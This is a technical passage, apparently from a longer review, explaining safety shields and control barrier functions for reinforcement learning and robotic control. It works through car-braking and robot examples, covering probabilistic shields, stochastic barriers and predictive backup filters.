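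- Policy A takes the deadly door on the left and the harmless door on the right. It fails in half of all runs, which is within the limit, so the shield must not interfere. The shield therefore has to allow the deadly door on the left.
- Policy B takes the harmless door on the left and the deadly door on the right. It also fails in half of all runs, so the shield has to allow the deadly door on the right.
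- Policy C takes the deadly door in both rooms. The shield has just had to allow each of these choices, so it leaves policy C unchanged, and the robot fails every time.

The shield cannot distinguish policy A from policy C when the robot is in the left room, because they behave identically there. They differ only in what they would have done in the right room, which the robot never enters in this run. Even a perfect memory of the run would not help, because a limit on probability applies across all the runs that could have happened, and the shield observes only one.

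The argument also works for limits other than 50%. For a limit of 10%, suppose the robot fails at once with probability 5%, finishes safely with probability 85%, and faces the coin and the two rooms with the remaining 10%. Policies A and B then fail with probability 5% + 5% = 10%, and policy C fails with probability 15%.

The conflict disappears when the limit is zero, because any action that could lead to failure is unacceptable regardless of what the policy does in other runs. The shield can therefore decide whether to block an action using only the current run.

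### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since a shield cannot have both properties, Heck and colleagues study what happens when it gives up part of one.

An *optimistic* shield assumes that the policy would have been as safe as possible in every run other than the one observed. It starts with a risk budget, the permitted failure probability minus the lowest achievable one. For the drone, the budget is 20% − 10% = 10%. At every step the shield adds up the extra risk that the policy has taken, weighted by the probability of having come this far:

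extra risk = Σ P(reaching this step) × (risk of the choice − lowest available risk).

The direct route in the first zone adds 19% − 10% = 9%, which fits the budget. In the second zone it would add another 0.9 × 9% = 8.1%, for a total of 17.1%. This is over budget, so the shield correctly forces the detour. An optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, but it is not always safe. In the example with two rooms, the deadly door on either side uses exactly the 50% budget, so the shield allows policy C.

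A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about every other run. It allows a risky action only if the policy has already been careful enough that no behaviour elsewhere could break the limit. Every policy is safe under this shield, but it also changes some policies that were safe already. For the drone, the definitions lead to these decisions:

| Proposed routes in zones 1 and 2 | Risk without a shield | δ-shield, δ = 0.5 | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
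|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, detour | 10% | No change | No change | No change |
| Detour, direct | 19% | No change | No change | No change |
| Direct, detour | 19% | No change | No change | Changes the first |
| Direct, direct | 27.1% | No change | Changes the second | Changes the first |

A *saturated* shield keeps every policy within the limit and could not allow one more policy without losing that guarantee. In the two-room example, one saturated shield allows the deadly door only on the left and another allows it only on the right. Others divide the risk, for example by letting the robot use each deadly door with probability up to one half. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every problem, but there are usually many and none is best for all policies, so the designer has to choose which safe policies to leave unchanged.

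Their practical method bases this decision on a log of the agent's past choices, each recorded with the run that led up to it. It starts with a strict shield and goes through the log, adding a choice to the permitted ones if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. The order matters because choices early in the log can use up the risk that later ones would need.

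The method can also build the shield while the agent is operating, but it must update the shield only between episodes because updating at every step would be unsafe. The shield would allow a robot in the left room to use the deadly door there because it had not yet given such permission in the right room. It would allow a robot in the right room to use the deadly door there for the same reason, so policy C would be allowed again.

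### How much freedom the new shields leave

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four models with between 15 and about 87,000 states: the slippery corridor, a battery-powered device that serves requests, and two drone deliveries. The table gives results for agents trained only for reward, with a permitted failure probability of 20%. In each cell, the first number is the probability of failure and the second is the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

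| Task | No shield | Strict | Additive δ-shield | Built during operation | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% / – | 0% / 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 94% | 12.5% / 97% |
| Battery | 47.9% / – | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 6.2% / 87% | 9.7% / 91% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% / – | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% | 20.0% / 66% |
| Large drone task | 91.2% / – | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% | 20.0% / 74% |

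The additive δ-shield was unpredictable. On the battery and small drone tasks, it blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the limit. On the large drone task, it stayed within the limit, though without any guarantee of doing so, and allowed more actions than the new shields. The constructed shields met the limit everywhere and allowed far more actions than the strict shield, particularly in the corridor. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as a strict shield, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

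Tightening the permitted failure probability to 5% removes much of the benefit. In the corridor, the constructed shields then allowed 2% of actions, the same as the strict shield. On the small drone task, they allowed about 25%, compared with 21% for the strict shield.

The shields needed modest computing resources. The slowest handled about 700 queries a second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. In most cases, the log-based shield came close to its final level of freedom after about 40,000 steps. The greater obstacle is that the guarantee assumes exact knowledge of every transition probability.

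### Probabilities learned from samples

Engineers rarely know those probabilities exactly. They can estimate them by trying each action many times in a simulator, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact may underestimate the risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, June 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval and protects against the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.

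The intervals must be wide enough that all are correct at once. Suppose the model has 1,000 possible transitions and the designer wants 95% confidence overall. Each interval may then miss the true value with probability at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. If a transition never occurs in 100 samples, its interval still extends up to about 10%. After 20,000 samples without an occurrence, it extends up to about 0.05%. No number of samples can reduce it to zero, so data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. The designer must either know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for those that do.

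At run time, the shield gives the agent a *violation budget*, the probability of failure it is still allowed. With each action, the agent also proposes how to divide this budget among the possible next states. The shield accepts the proposal if each of those states gets a budget at least as large as the lowest failure probability achievable from it, and if the average budget over the next states, under the worst-case probabilities in the intervals, does not exceed the current budget.

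Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows this procedure meets the limit. They also prove that the procedure still allows as much reward as any safe policy could earn, provided that the lowest achievable risks are calculated exactly and the simplified model does not merge situations in which a safe policy would need to act differently. This second result is consistent with the impossibility proof because the agent declares how it will divide its budget, which substitutes for the knowledge about other runs that an ordinary shield lacks. In the example with two rooms, the agent has to make this division before the coin lands. Policy A assigns 100% to the left room and nothing to the right, which averages 50%. Policy C would need 100% in both, so the shield rejects that division at the start.

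The 95% confidence refers to the data collection. If engineers repeated the process many times, drawing new samples and building a new shield each time, at least 95% of the shields would keep every policy that follows the procedure within the limit. The remaining shields might use intervals that do not contain a true probability, and the theorem does not cover them. A shield uses the same intervals in every episode, so an error in them can affect every episode, and running the machine longer does not average it out. The confidence also does not cover differences between the simulator and the real world, or changes in the environment after sampling.

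In experiments on media streaming, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pac-Man, the robust shields met the required level of safety. Shields computed as if the estimated probabilities were exact often fell short of it when there was little data. With small samples, the robust method led to lower reward. In one version of Pac-Man, the intervals from the smallest samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With up to 20,000 samples of each action in each state, results came close to those of a shield that used the true probabilities. The safety figures come from only 15 test episodes per configuration, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the measurements. The method also requires sampling every action in every state, including dangerous ones, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real machine.

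### A shield without a model

In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) build a shield without a model. Their algorithm, ProSh, trains a neural network to estimate the lowest future cost the agent could achieve after each action. The agent has a cost budget, and when its proposed mix of actions would exceed that budget by the network's estimates, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost.

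Despite its name, this shield enforces only an expected-cost constraint, and only up to the network's estimation error. If the estimate is wrong by at most Δ for every state and action, the expected discounted cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of up to 20, while the budgets in the paper's experiments were 5 and 10. Such an error bound is also hard to establish for a neural network.

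ProSh did considerably better in practice than this bound requires. Its average cost stayed within the budget throughout training on two tasks with a speed limit, and after a short initial period on two circling tasks. On two harder navigation tasks the average was also below the budget, though on one of them the variation between three training runs extended above it. Most of the standard algorithms in the comparison exceeded the budget on most tasks. A version of Sauté RL stayed within the budget on all six, but earned almost no reward on the two navigation tasks.

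## Control barrier functions

A shield checks each action against a table of finitely many states. This works for a water tank measured in whole litres, but a car's gap and speed vary continuously, and a grid fine enough for a robot arm would be far too large. A *control barrier function* (CBF) replaces the table with a formula h that assigns a number to every state. The filter keeps the machine among the states where h ≥ 0 by limiting how fast h may fall.

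### The condition on h

The standard theory covers systems whose motion is *affine in the action*:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, u is the action, and the dot means rate of change over time. The term f(x) is how the state changes without any action, and g(x)u is the effect of the action, which is proportional to u. The car fits this form if u is its acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The gap changes at the rate −v whatever the policy does at that moment, and the speed v changes at the rate u.

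The rate of change of h is then affine in the action too:

ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u,

where the gradient ∇h lists how much h changes with each state variable. The function h is a CBF if, in every state with h ≥ 0, at least one available action satisfies

ḣ ≥ −αh

for a fixed number α > 0. The filter allows only actions that satisfy this inequality. When h is large it may fall quickly, and as h approaches zero its permitted rate of fall approaches zero as well.

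To see why h stays non-negative, consider the quantity e^(αt)h. Its rate of change is e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above, so the quantity never drops below its starting value h(0). Therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

If h starts above zero, it can get closer and closer to zero but never reaches it.

Earlier barrier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere in the set, so h could never decrease. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) argued that this is too restrictive away from the boundary and set out the looser condition. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in their overview *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system stays in a set exactly when h does not decrease at the set's boundary. Many papers replace αh with any increasing function of h that is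 zero at h = 0. Under some conditions on the set's shape, every closed and bounded set that a controller can keep a system inside then has a CBF.

### The nearest allowed action

Usually many actions satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal, u_π, by solving

minimise |u − u_π|² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −αh.

This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues mention controllers of this type that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

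With a single constraint and no limits on the action, there is a formula for the answer. Let r be the value of ḣ + αh under the policy's own proposal. If r ≥ 0, the filter changes nothing. If r is negative, the filter outputs

u = u_π − r(∇h·g) / |∇h·g|².

The correction points in the direction that raises ḣ fastest and is just large enough to meet the condition. Suppose a robot on a flat floor is 2 m from a wall, and its policy chooses its velocity directly. With h equal to the distance and α = 1, the robot may approach the wall at no more than 2 m/s. If the policy proposes 3 m/s towards the wall and 4 m/s along it, the filter reduces the first component to 2 m/s and leaves the second unchanged.

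### The car's braking limit

For the car, take h = d − v²/(2a) with a = 5 m/s². This is the distance the car would have left after an emergency stop, and it equals the reachability value function for the same problem. Its rate of change is

ḣ = −v − (v/a)u.

Substituting this into ḣ ≥ −αh and solving for u gives the filter's limit on acceleration:

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

Suppose α = 1 per second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. With a gap of 50 m, h is 10 m and the limit is 5 × (10/20 − 1) = −2.5 m/s², so the car must brake with at least half its full braking force. With a gap of 40 m, h is zero and the limit is −5 m/s², which is full braking. With a gap of 100 m, the limit is +10 m/s². Few cars can accelerate that hard, so in practice the filter imposes no restriction.

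The closed-form formula gives the same answer. If the policy proposes coasting at 50 m, then r = −20 + 10 = −10 and ∇h·g = −v/a = −4. The correction is −(−10)(−4)/16 = −2.5 m/s². If the policy had proposed braking at 3 m/s², r would have been +2 and the filter would have left the action unchanged.

When the policy outputs a coast command, the filter holds ḣ at −αh. At a gap of 60 m, the car's spare distance h is 20 m. It then falls to 7.4 m after one second, 2.7 m after two and 1.0 m after three.

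### What α changes

At 20 m/s, the filter starts to block coasting when the gap falls below 40 + 20/α metres.

| α (per second) | Coasting allowed down to | Acceleration limit at 50 m | Acceleration limit at 45 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 m | −3.75 m/s² | −4.4 m/s² |
| 1 | 60 m | −2.5 m/s² | −3.75 m/s² |
| 2 | 50 m | 0 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 5 | 44 m | +7.5 m/s² | +1.25 m/s² |

All four filters protect the same set of states and require full braking at 40 m, but they differ in how early they intervene. A small α makes the car brake early and gently, while a very large α behaves like the perfect filter, which intervenes only at the last moment. With α = 0, the condition becomes the older rule ḣ ≥ 0, and the limit is −5 m/s² at every gap, so even a car a kilometre from the wall would have to brake as hard as it could.

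### When the action works only indirectly

The formula d − v²/(2a) contains the speed, which the brakes change directly. If a designer instead used h = d, based on the requirement d ≥ 0, then ḣ = −v. The action does not appear in this derivative, so the condition does not constrain braking. The *relative degree* of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears, which is 2 for h = d.

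Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, solve this with a chain of conditions, which they illustrate on a car following another car. For the wall, the chain has two links. The first defines a new function,

ψ = ḣ + α₁h = α₁d − v.

While ψ ≥ 0, the gap satisfies the ordinary CBF condition. Since ψ contains the speed, the filter can enforce ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ, which works out as

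u ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v.

The gap is then a *higher-order CBF*. The car must start with both d ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0.

This construction does not account for the limits of the brakes. With α₁ = α₂ = 1, the car may travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m, where the formula requires it to brake at 20 m/s², four times its maximum. If both constants are 0.25, the formula never requires more than 5 m/s² at speeds up to 20 m/s, so the car is safe, but the smallest permitted gap at 20 m/s becomes 80 m, twice what it needs. Xiao and Belta make a similar adjustment by scaling down the functions in the chain. In their simulations, the results depended heavily on whether those functions were linear, quadratic or square roots.

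Higher-order CBFs are common in robotics because motors produce forces and most safety rules concern positions. Ames, Coogan and colleagues describe a simulated two-legged robot that uses them to cross stepping stones. Two barriers keep its swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so the foot lands on the next stone.

### Discrete steps and margins

For a system that moves in steps, the corresponding condition compares h now with h at the next step:

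h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ βh(xₜ), with β between 0 and 1.

After t steps, h is at least βᵗ times its starting value. If the car checks its action every tenth of a second, β = 0.9 roughly matches α = 1. At 20 m/s with a gap of 50 m, h must be at least 9 m at the next step, so the car must brake at about 2.48 m/s² or harder.

The drawback is a harder optimisation problem. The car's next h depends on the square of its next speed, so the action appears squared in the constraint. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* that for nonlinear systems the problem is usually non-convex, so it is slow to solve and the solver may return a poor answer. They instead learn a function of both state and action whose form keeps the problem convex.

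Robust versions add a margin η to the continuous condition:

ḣ ≥ −αh + η.

Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, use such a margin when the filter's model leaves out fast dynamics, such as the electrical behaviour of a robot arm's motors. They prove that the full system stays safe if those dynamics are fast enough, and test the method on simulated two- and six-joint arms.

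For the car at 20 m/s, brakes that deliver 0.5 m/s² less than the filter commands reduce ḣ by 4 × 0.5 = 2 m/s, which a margin of η = 2 m/s covers. With this margin, the filter commands 3 m/s² of braking at 50 m, and the brakes deliver the required 2.5 m/s². But at 40 m the tightened condition requires 5.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. The designer must therefore leave some braking in reserve when choosing h. If the formula uses a = 4 for brakes that can deliver 5, the boundary at 20 m/s moves from 40 m to 50 m, and full braking there satisfies the condition with 5 m/s to spare.

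The condition can also move the system back toward the set after it has left. If noise or a modelling error pushes h below zero, −αh is positive, so any action that meets the condition makes h rise. Ames, Coogan and colleagues stress this as a practical advantage, but it helps only if such an action exists. At 20 m/s and 39 m from the wall, the car would have to brake at 5.25 m/s² to meet the condition.

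### Finding a valid h

The guarantee holds only if the machine always has an action that meets the condition. Drivers often follow a headway rule, such as staying 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. Ames, Xu and colleagues first expressed this rule as h = d − 1.8v for cruise control, which is a valid CBF if the car can brake and accelerate without limit. In their simulation, the car kept its headway behind a slower vehicle but exceeded normal comfort limits on acceleration, so they designed another barrier that accounts for those limits.

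The same formula fails more seriously when there is a wall ahead. At 20 m/s it permits a gap of 36 m, although the car needs 40 m to stop. At that gap the condition requires braking at 20/1.8 ≈ 11 m/s². The formula is valid for this car only up to 9 m/s.

No general method produces a valid h for every machine. According to He and colleagues, this is true even when the designer knows all the constraints. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) lists the problem first among its challenges. Designers often write h by hand, and the result may be unsafe or needlessly cautious.

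One good way to construct a CBF is to pick a simple evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and define h as the smallest safety margin that would occur if the machine carried it out from its current state. Ames, Coogan and colleagues give mild conditions under which this h is a CBF. For the car, full braking at 5 m/s² gives h = d − v²/(2 × 5). Gentler braking at 2.5 m/s² gives h = d − v²/(2 × 2.5), which is also valid but keeps the car at least 80 m away at 20 m/s. Ames, Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to sideways motion to keep a car in its lane. Their h is the distance left to the lane limit minus the square of the sideways speed divided by twice the largest sideways acceleration.

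For a complicated machine, the manoeuvre has no such formula. It has to be simulated, and computing how its outcome changes with each state variable gets harder as the number of variables grows. Backup CBFs do both while the machine is running, and neural CBFs approximate h with a trained network. If the dynamics are polynomials, *sum-of-squares programming* can search for a polynomial h together with a proof that it is valid. The search involves products of unknowns, so in practice it fixes some of them, solves for the others, then swaps the two groups and repeats. The set it finds may be smaller than necessary.

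### When no action is left

A quadratic program has no solution if its constraints contradict one another. In *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions*, Panja (2024) writes that the causes include limits on the action, the choice of α, and conflicts between barriers.

Suppose a lorry is following the car so closely that the car must not brake harder than 2 m/s². At 20 m/s and 50 m from the wall, the wall's barrier requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s². The car can satisfy either rule alone but not both at once.

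A common fix is a *slack variable*, which lets the solver break a constraint in return for a penalty. The program then always has a solution, but safety is no longer guaranteed. If both rules have the same heavy penalty, the solution is halfway between them, and the car brakes at 2.25 m/s². Then h falls at 11 m/s, faster than the permitted 10. At 40 m the car brakes at 3.5 m/s², and h drops below zero at a rate of 6 m/s, after which the car cannot avoid the wall.

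Ames, Xu and colleagues put slack only on the performance goal. In their cruise controller, reaching the desired speed is a soft constraint that the program may violate, while keeping a safe distance is a hard constraint. This resolves conflicts between speed and safety, but not conflicts between two safety constraints.

Changing α sometimes removes the conflict with the lorry. With α = 2, the wall's barrier allows coasting at 50 m, but at 40 m every α requires full braking, so the conflict returns. The designer has to change h, for instance to d − v²/(2 × 2), which never requires braking harder than 2 m/s² but keeps the car at least 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s.

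Engineers can now look for such conflicts in linear systems before the machine runs. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use linear programs to certify that every state in a region has an allowed action. Their conditions also identify conflicts that no choice of α can remove. They demonstrate the method on an aircraft and a double integrator, a mass that a force pushes along a line, much like the car.

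Another approach merges several barriers into one. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, combine M barriers as

h̃ = −(1/β) log(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M)),

where β is now a smoothing constant. This smooth function is never larger than the smallest barrier and at most (log M)/β below it. Keeping h̃ ≥ 0 therefore keeps every barrier non-negative, and the closed-form filter applies again. The merged program has only one constraint, but the designer must still show that the machine's limits allow some action to meet it.

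### Control at intervals

The proof that h stays non-negative requires the condition to hold at every instant. A computer checks the condition at intervals and keeps the action constant in between, so the condition may fail before the next check.

With a large α, that can be enough to cause a crash. With α = 20, a car at 20 m/s and 41 m from the wall has an acceleration limit of 5 × (20/20 − 1) = 0, so the filter allows it to coast. At ten checks a second, the car travels 2 m before the next check, which leaves too little room to stop.

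While this car coasts or brakes, it can safely hold the permitted action for a whole interval Δt if α × Δt is below 1. With ten checks a second, α must be below 10. With a thousand, it can be anything below 1,000, because the car covers only 2 cm between checks. Other systems need their own bound on how much h can change during an interval, which the designer can add to the condition as a margin. The discrete-time condition avoids the problem for the car by testing the predicted state at the end of the step.

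### Halting in front of an obstacle

A robot with a safety filter can stay safe and never finish its task. Suppose a robot moves in a plane towards a target at (0, 0), and a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0). The policy sets the robot's velocity to (−x, −y), where (x, y) is its position, so the robot heads straight for the target. The filter removes any part of the velocity that points into the obstacle. If the robot reaches (4, 0), on the obstacle's edge, its whole velocity points into the obstacle, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops.

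This halt is an *undesired equilibrium*, a resting point that exists only because of the filter. Here it is unstable, because a small push sideways lets the robot slide around the obstacle. With a different policy, whose velocity is (−x, −5y), the robot would still reach the target from anywhere in open space, but it moves back toward the line y = 0 so strongly that the obstacle can trap it. If it touches the obstacle within about 41 degrees of (4, 0), measured from the obstacle's centre, it slides to that point and stays there.

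The problem has been known since at least 2020, when *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* reported that a filter can trap a system away from its target. Chen and colleagues add that a filter can also make a system circle forever or move away without limit, even if the policy alone would always reach the target.

They try to remove this behaviour by training the policy, α, and the weights that define the "nearest" action together. Each round simulates the filtered system from 512 starting points and reduces a score based on the distance from the target, both along the way and at the end. Another constraint ensures that the policy still reaches the target without the filter. Safety does not depend on the outcome of training, because the barrier stays fixed.

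In a disk-shaped safe area, the initial controller had two undesired equilibria, one of them a trap. Chen and colleagues observed none after training. In a box with five elliptical obstacles, the initial controller had three traps and one unstable equilibrium. After training, the only undesired equilibria left were unstable, and every sampled trajectory reached the target.

With a single obstacle and a linear policy, there is always at least one undesired equilibrium where the robot halts, and at best it is unstable. This is because the robot passes the obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, and a continuous rule cannot switch between the two without some starting point from which the robot does neither. An unstable equilibrium is a minor problem in practice, since small disturbances free the robot. But all these experiments used linear policies and a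 point that moves in a plane with no limit on its speed. Chen and colleagues leave nonlinear policies and more general systems to future work.

### Random disturbances

If noise constantly acts on the system, h can fall suddenly whatever the filter does. A *stochastic CBF* therefore limits the expected rate of change of h. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) reported a proof that this keeps a system safe with probability one if the controller knows the true state. Five later papers used the result for ordinary barriers, which are zero at the boundary.

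That result is false. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a counterexample with no control. A point moves along a line by Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with no preferred direction, and h is its position. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is above −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. But if the point starts at 1 and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the point has a 32% chance of crossing zero within a second and a 92% chance within 100 seconds.

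The error is in the original proof's induction. The proof divides time into intervals at the moments when h crosses a chosen level, then shows that the claim holds on each interval. But once Brownian motion touches a level, it immediately crosses it infinitely often. All the intervals therefore shrink to a single moment, and the proof does not cover any time after it.

So and colleagues give a new proof that *reciprocal* barriers, such as 1/h, which grow to infinity at the boundary, do guarantee safety with probability one. The resulting condition on h has an extra term. Near the boundary, the expected rate of change of h must be at least about σ²/h, where σ measures how strongly the noise moves h. With σ = 1, the controller must push h upwards at about 10 per second when h is 0.1, and at about 100 per second when h is 0.01.

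A push that grows without limit near the boundary does not always keep the system from reaching it. As So and colleagues prove, a push of 1/√h leaves some chance of reaching the boundary, while 1/(2h) leaves none. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also notes that the action must be unbounded at the boundary. No motor or brake can provide an unlimited push, so a machine with ordinary limits cannot use this guarantee unless the noise fades as the machine nears the boundary.

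What remains is a bound on the probability of failure over a limited time. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, designed a stochastic CBF for estimating the probability that a system stays in its safe set. A simple bound also follows from the original condition. Suppose the expected rate of change of h is at least −αh until h reaches zero, and h never exceeds some maximum M. Then

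P(h stays above zero for T seconds) ≥ (h(0)/M) e^(−αT).

The reasoning is similar to the proof without noise. The average of e^(αt)h over all runs, counting runs where h has reached zero as zero, never falls below h(0). After T seconds, e^(αt)h is at most e^(αT)M in each surviving run, so the fraction of runs that survive is at least h(0)/(e^(αT)M).

With α = 0.01 per second and a start at the maximum, the bound guarantees a survival probability of at least 90% over ten seconds and 55% over a minute. With α = 1 per second, the guaranteed minimum over ten seconds is below 0.01%, although the true probability may be much higher. A large α lets the policy act freely until late, but it also makes this bound almost useless.

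## Filters that predict ahead and filters that are learned

For many machines, nobody can write down a barrier function that is valid in every state. A filter can instead use a model to predict, before each action, the state that action would lead to, then simulate a *backup policy*, a simple and trusted controller, from that state. The filter allows the action if the backup policy would bring the machine to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely.

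### One check on the car

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its backup policy is full braking at 5 m/s². The learned policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. In that time the car would cover 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s, and it would then need 20.2²/10 = 40.80 m to stop.

With a gap of 50 m, the car would have 47.99 m left, so the filter allows the action. With a gap of 42.5 m, it would have only 40.49 m left, so the filter brakes instead. The car then stops 2.5 m from the wall.

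A CBF filter with α = 1 would already require braking at 2.5 m/s² in the 50 m case. Both filters keep the car from hitting the wall, but the CBF filter limits how fast the spare distance may shrink, while the simulation-based filter only requires that some remain after the next step. The simulation-based filter therefore intervenes later and brakes harder.

### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposed this method, called *model predictive shielding* (MPS), for robots with known, deterministic dynamics. A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy, starting there, reaches an invariant set within N steps without failing. The states at rest in front of the wall are one such set.

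From a recoverable state, the filter allows a proposed action if it leads to another recoverable state. If the action would not, the filter runs the backup policy, and the robot takes the first step of an escape that is already known to work. The rest of that escape is still available at the next step, so the next state is also recoverable. By induction, a robot that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, and the filter always has an escape available.

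The filter runs only one simulation of at most N steps for each decision, whereas a precomputed set has to cover every state in advance. This difference matters most in unfamiliar surroundings, where the filter can simulate the obstacles the robot currently detects, while a precomputed set would have to cover every possible arrangement of obstacles. If the simulation runs out of time, the filter can treat the action as unsafe and use the backup policy.

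A car can brake as its backup, but a running robot needs a way to stop without falling over. Bastani splits the backup policy into a recovery policy, which brings the robot to a standstill, and a second controller that holds it there. He tested this on a simulated cart that has to move right while balancing a pole. The learned policy had trained on runs of 200 steps and kept the pole within its limits for that long. On runs of 1,000 steps it travelled far, but almost none of the states it visited were safe. With the filter, every state was safe at both lengths, though the cart did not travel as far. Without the recovery policy, the filter kept the cart close to a standstill.

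### The predictive safety filter

MPS switches to the backup policy even when a small correction would be enough. With a gap of 42.5 m, the car could safely accelerate at 1.2 m/s², but MPS applies full braking. The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, looks for the smallest correction. At every step it plans N actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} by solving

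minimise |u₀ − u_π| subject to: all predicted states and actions stay within their limits, and the last state lies in a terminal set.

Here u_π is the policy's proposal, and the *terminal set* is a set of states that a known controller can keep safe. The filter applies only u₀ and plans again at the next step. If it cannot find a new N-step plan, the last N − 1 actions of the old plan still lead to the terminal set, so the problem with horizon N − 1 has a solution. The filter can keep shortening the horizon until the machine reaches the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

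The horizon has to be long enough for the system to reach the terminal set. If the car plans in steps of 0.1 seconds and its terminal set contains only states at rest, 20 steps are enough to stop from 10 m/s but not from 20 m/s. The designer can extend the horizon to 40 steps or choose a larger terminal set.

If the model is slightly wrong, the machine will not end up exactly where planned, so the old plan may no longer work. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits for later steps of the plan to leave room for corrections. With their experiment's settings, the limits shrink by 2% one step ahead and by about 38% twenty steps ahead. They prove that, for any such tightening, the system stays safe with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough. In their simulation, a controller learned to swing a pendulum upright without letting it go more than 5 degrees past vertical.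 It succeeded after eight episodes, or about 30 seconds, without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved.

If the error is larger than the tightening allows for, the filter may find no plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) notes that even minor deviations from the model can cause this. It adds a second optimisation problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

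Even a working filter may let a car weave within its lane. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint that makes the car converge on a reference path, and demonstrates it on a driver-assistance task.

### Backup CBFs

A *backup CBF* also simulates the backup policy, but its barrier h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated trajectory. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) explains the method step by step. At each moment, the filter calculates how the current action would change the margin at each point of that trajectory. A quadratic program then finds the action closest to the policy's proposal that keeps these margins from falling too fast. If the backup is full braking, the car's barrier is the same as before.

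The backup policy guarantees that the quadratic program has a solution, even though the policy never has to run. An arbitrary hand-written barrier does not guarantee this. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues found that with a good backup policy, the protected set is close to the largest possible one in many practical problems.

### Gatekeeper and the choice of when to switch

MPS checks only what would happen if the backup policy took over after one step. A method called *gatekeeper* also checks later switches. It simulates the learned policy for various lengths of time, each followed by the backup policy, and picks the longest run of the learned policy after which the backup policy still escapes successfully. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) explains that simulating the learned policy alone would not be enough, because its trajectory might break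 a constraint or end in a state from which a later violation is unavoidable.

For the car with a 50 m gap, gatekeeper would find that the policy can accelerate for 0.3 seconds before braking, which would leave the car 1.5 m from the wall. MPS would allow the same three steps one at a time. Looking further ahead gives the car no extra freedom, because accelerating towards a wall never makes it easier to stop. The filters respond to the proposed +2 m/s² as follows:

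| Filter | What it computes at each step | Action at 50 m | Action at 42.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | One simulation: the proposed action, then the backup policy | +2 m/s² | −5 m/s² |
| gatekeeper | Several simulations with different switching times | +2 m/s² | −5 m/s² |
| Predictive safety filter | The nearest action that begins a safe plan | +2 m/s² | +1.2 m/s² |
| Backup CBF, α = 1 | A barrier from the simulated escape, then the nearest allowed action | −2.5 m/s² | −4.4 m/s² |

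When obstacles move, waiting can make an escape possible, and gatekeeper then has an advantage over MPS. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) prove that gatekeeper does not intervene in any state where MPS does not, and sometimes avoids intervening where MPS would, provided its search includes switching to the backup controller after one step. The same holds when gatekeeper is compared with backup CBFs, except possibly at the edge of the region where the CBF does not intervene.

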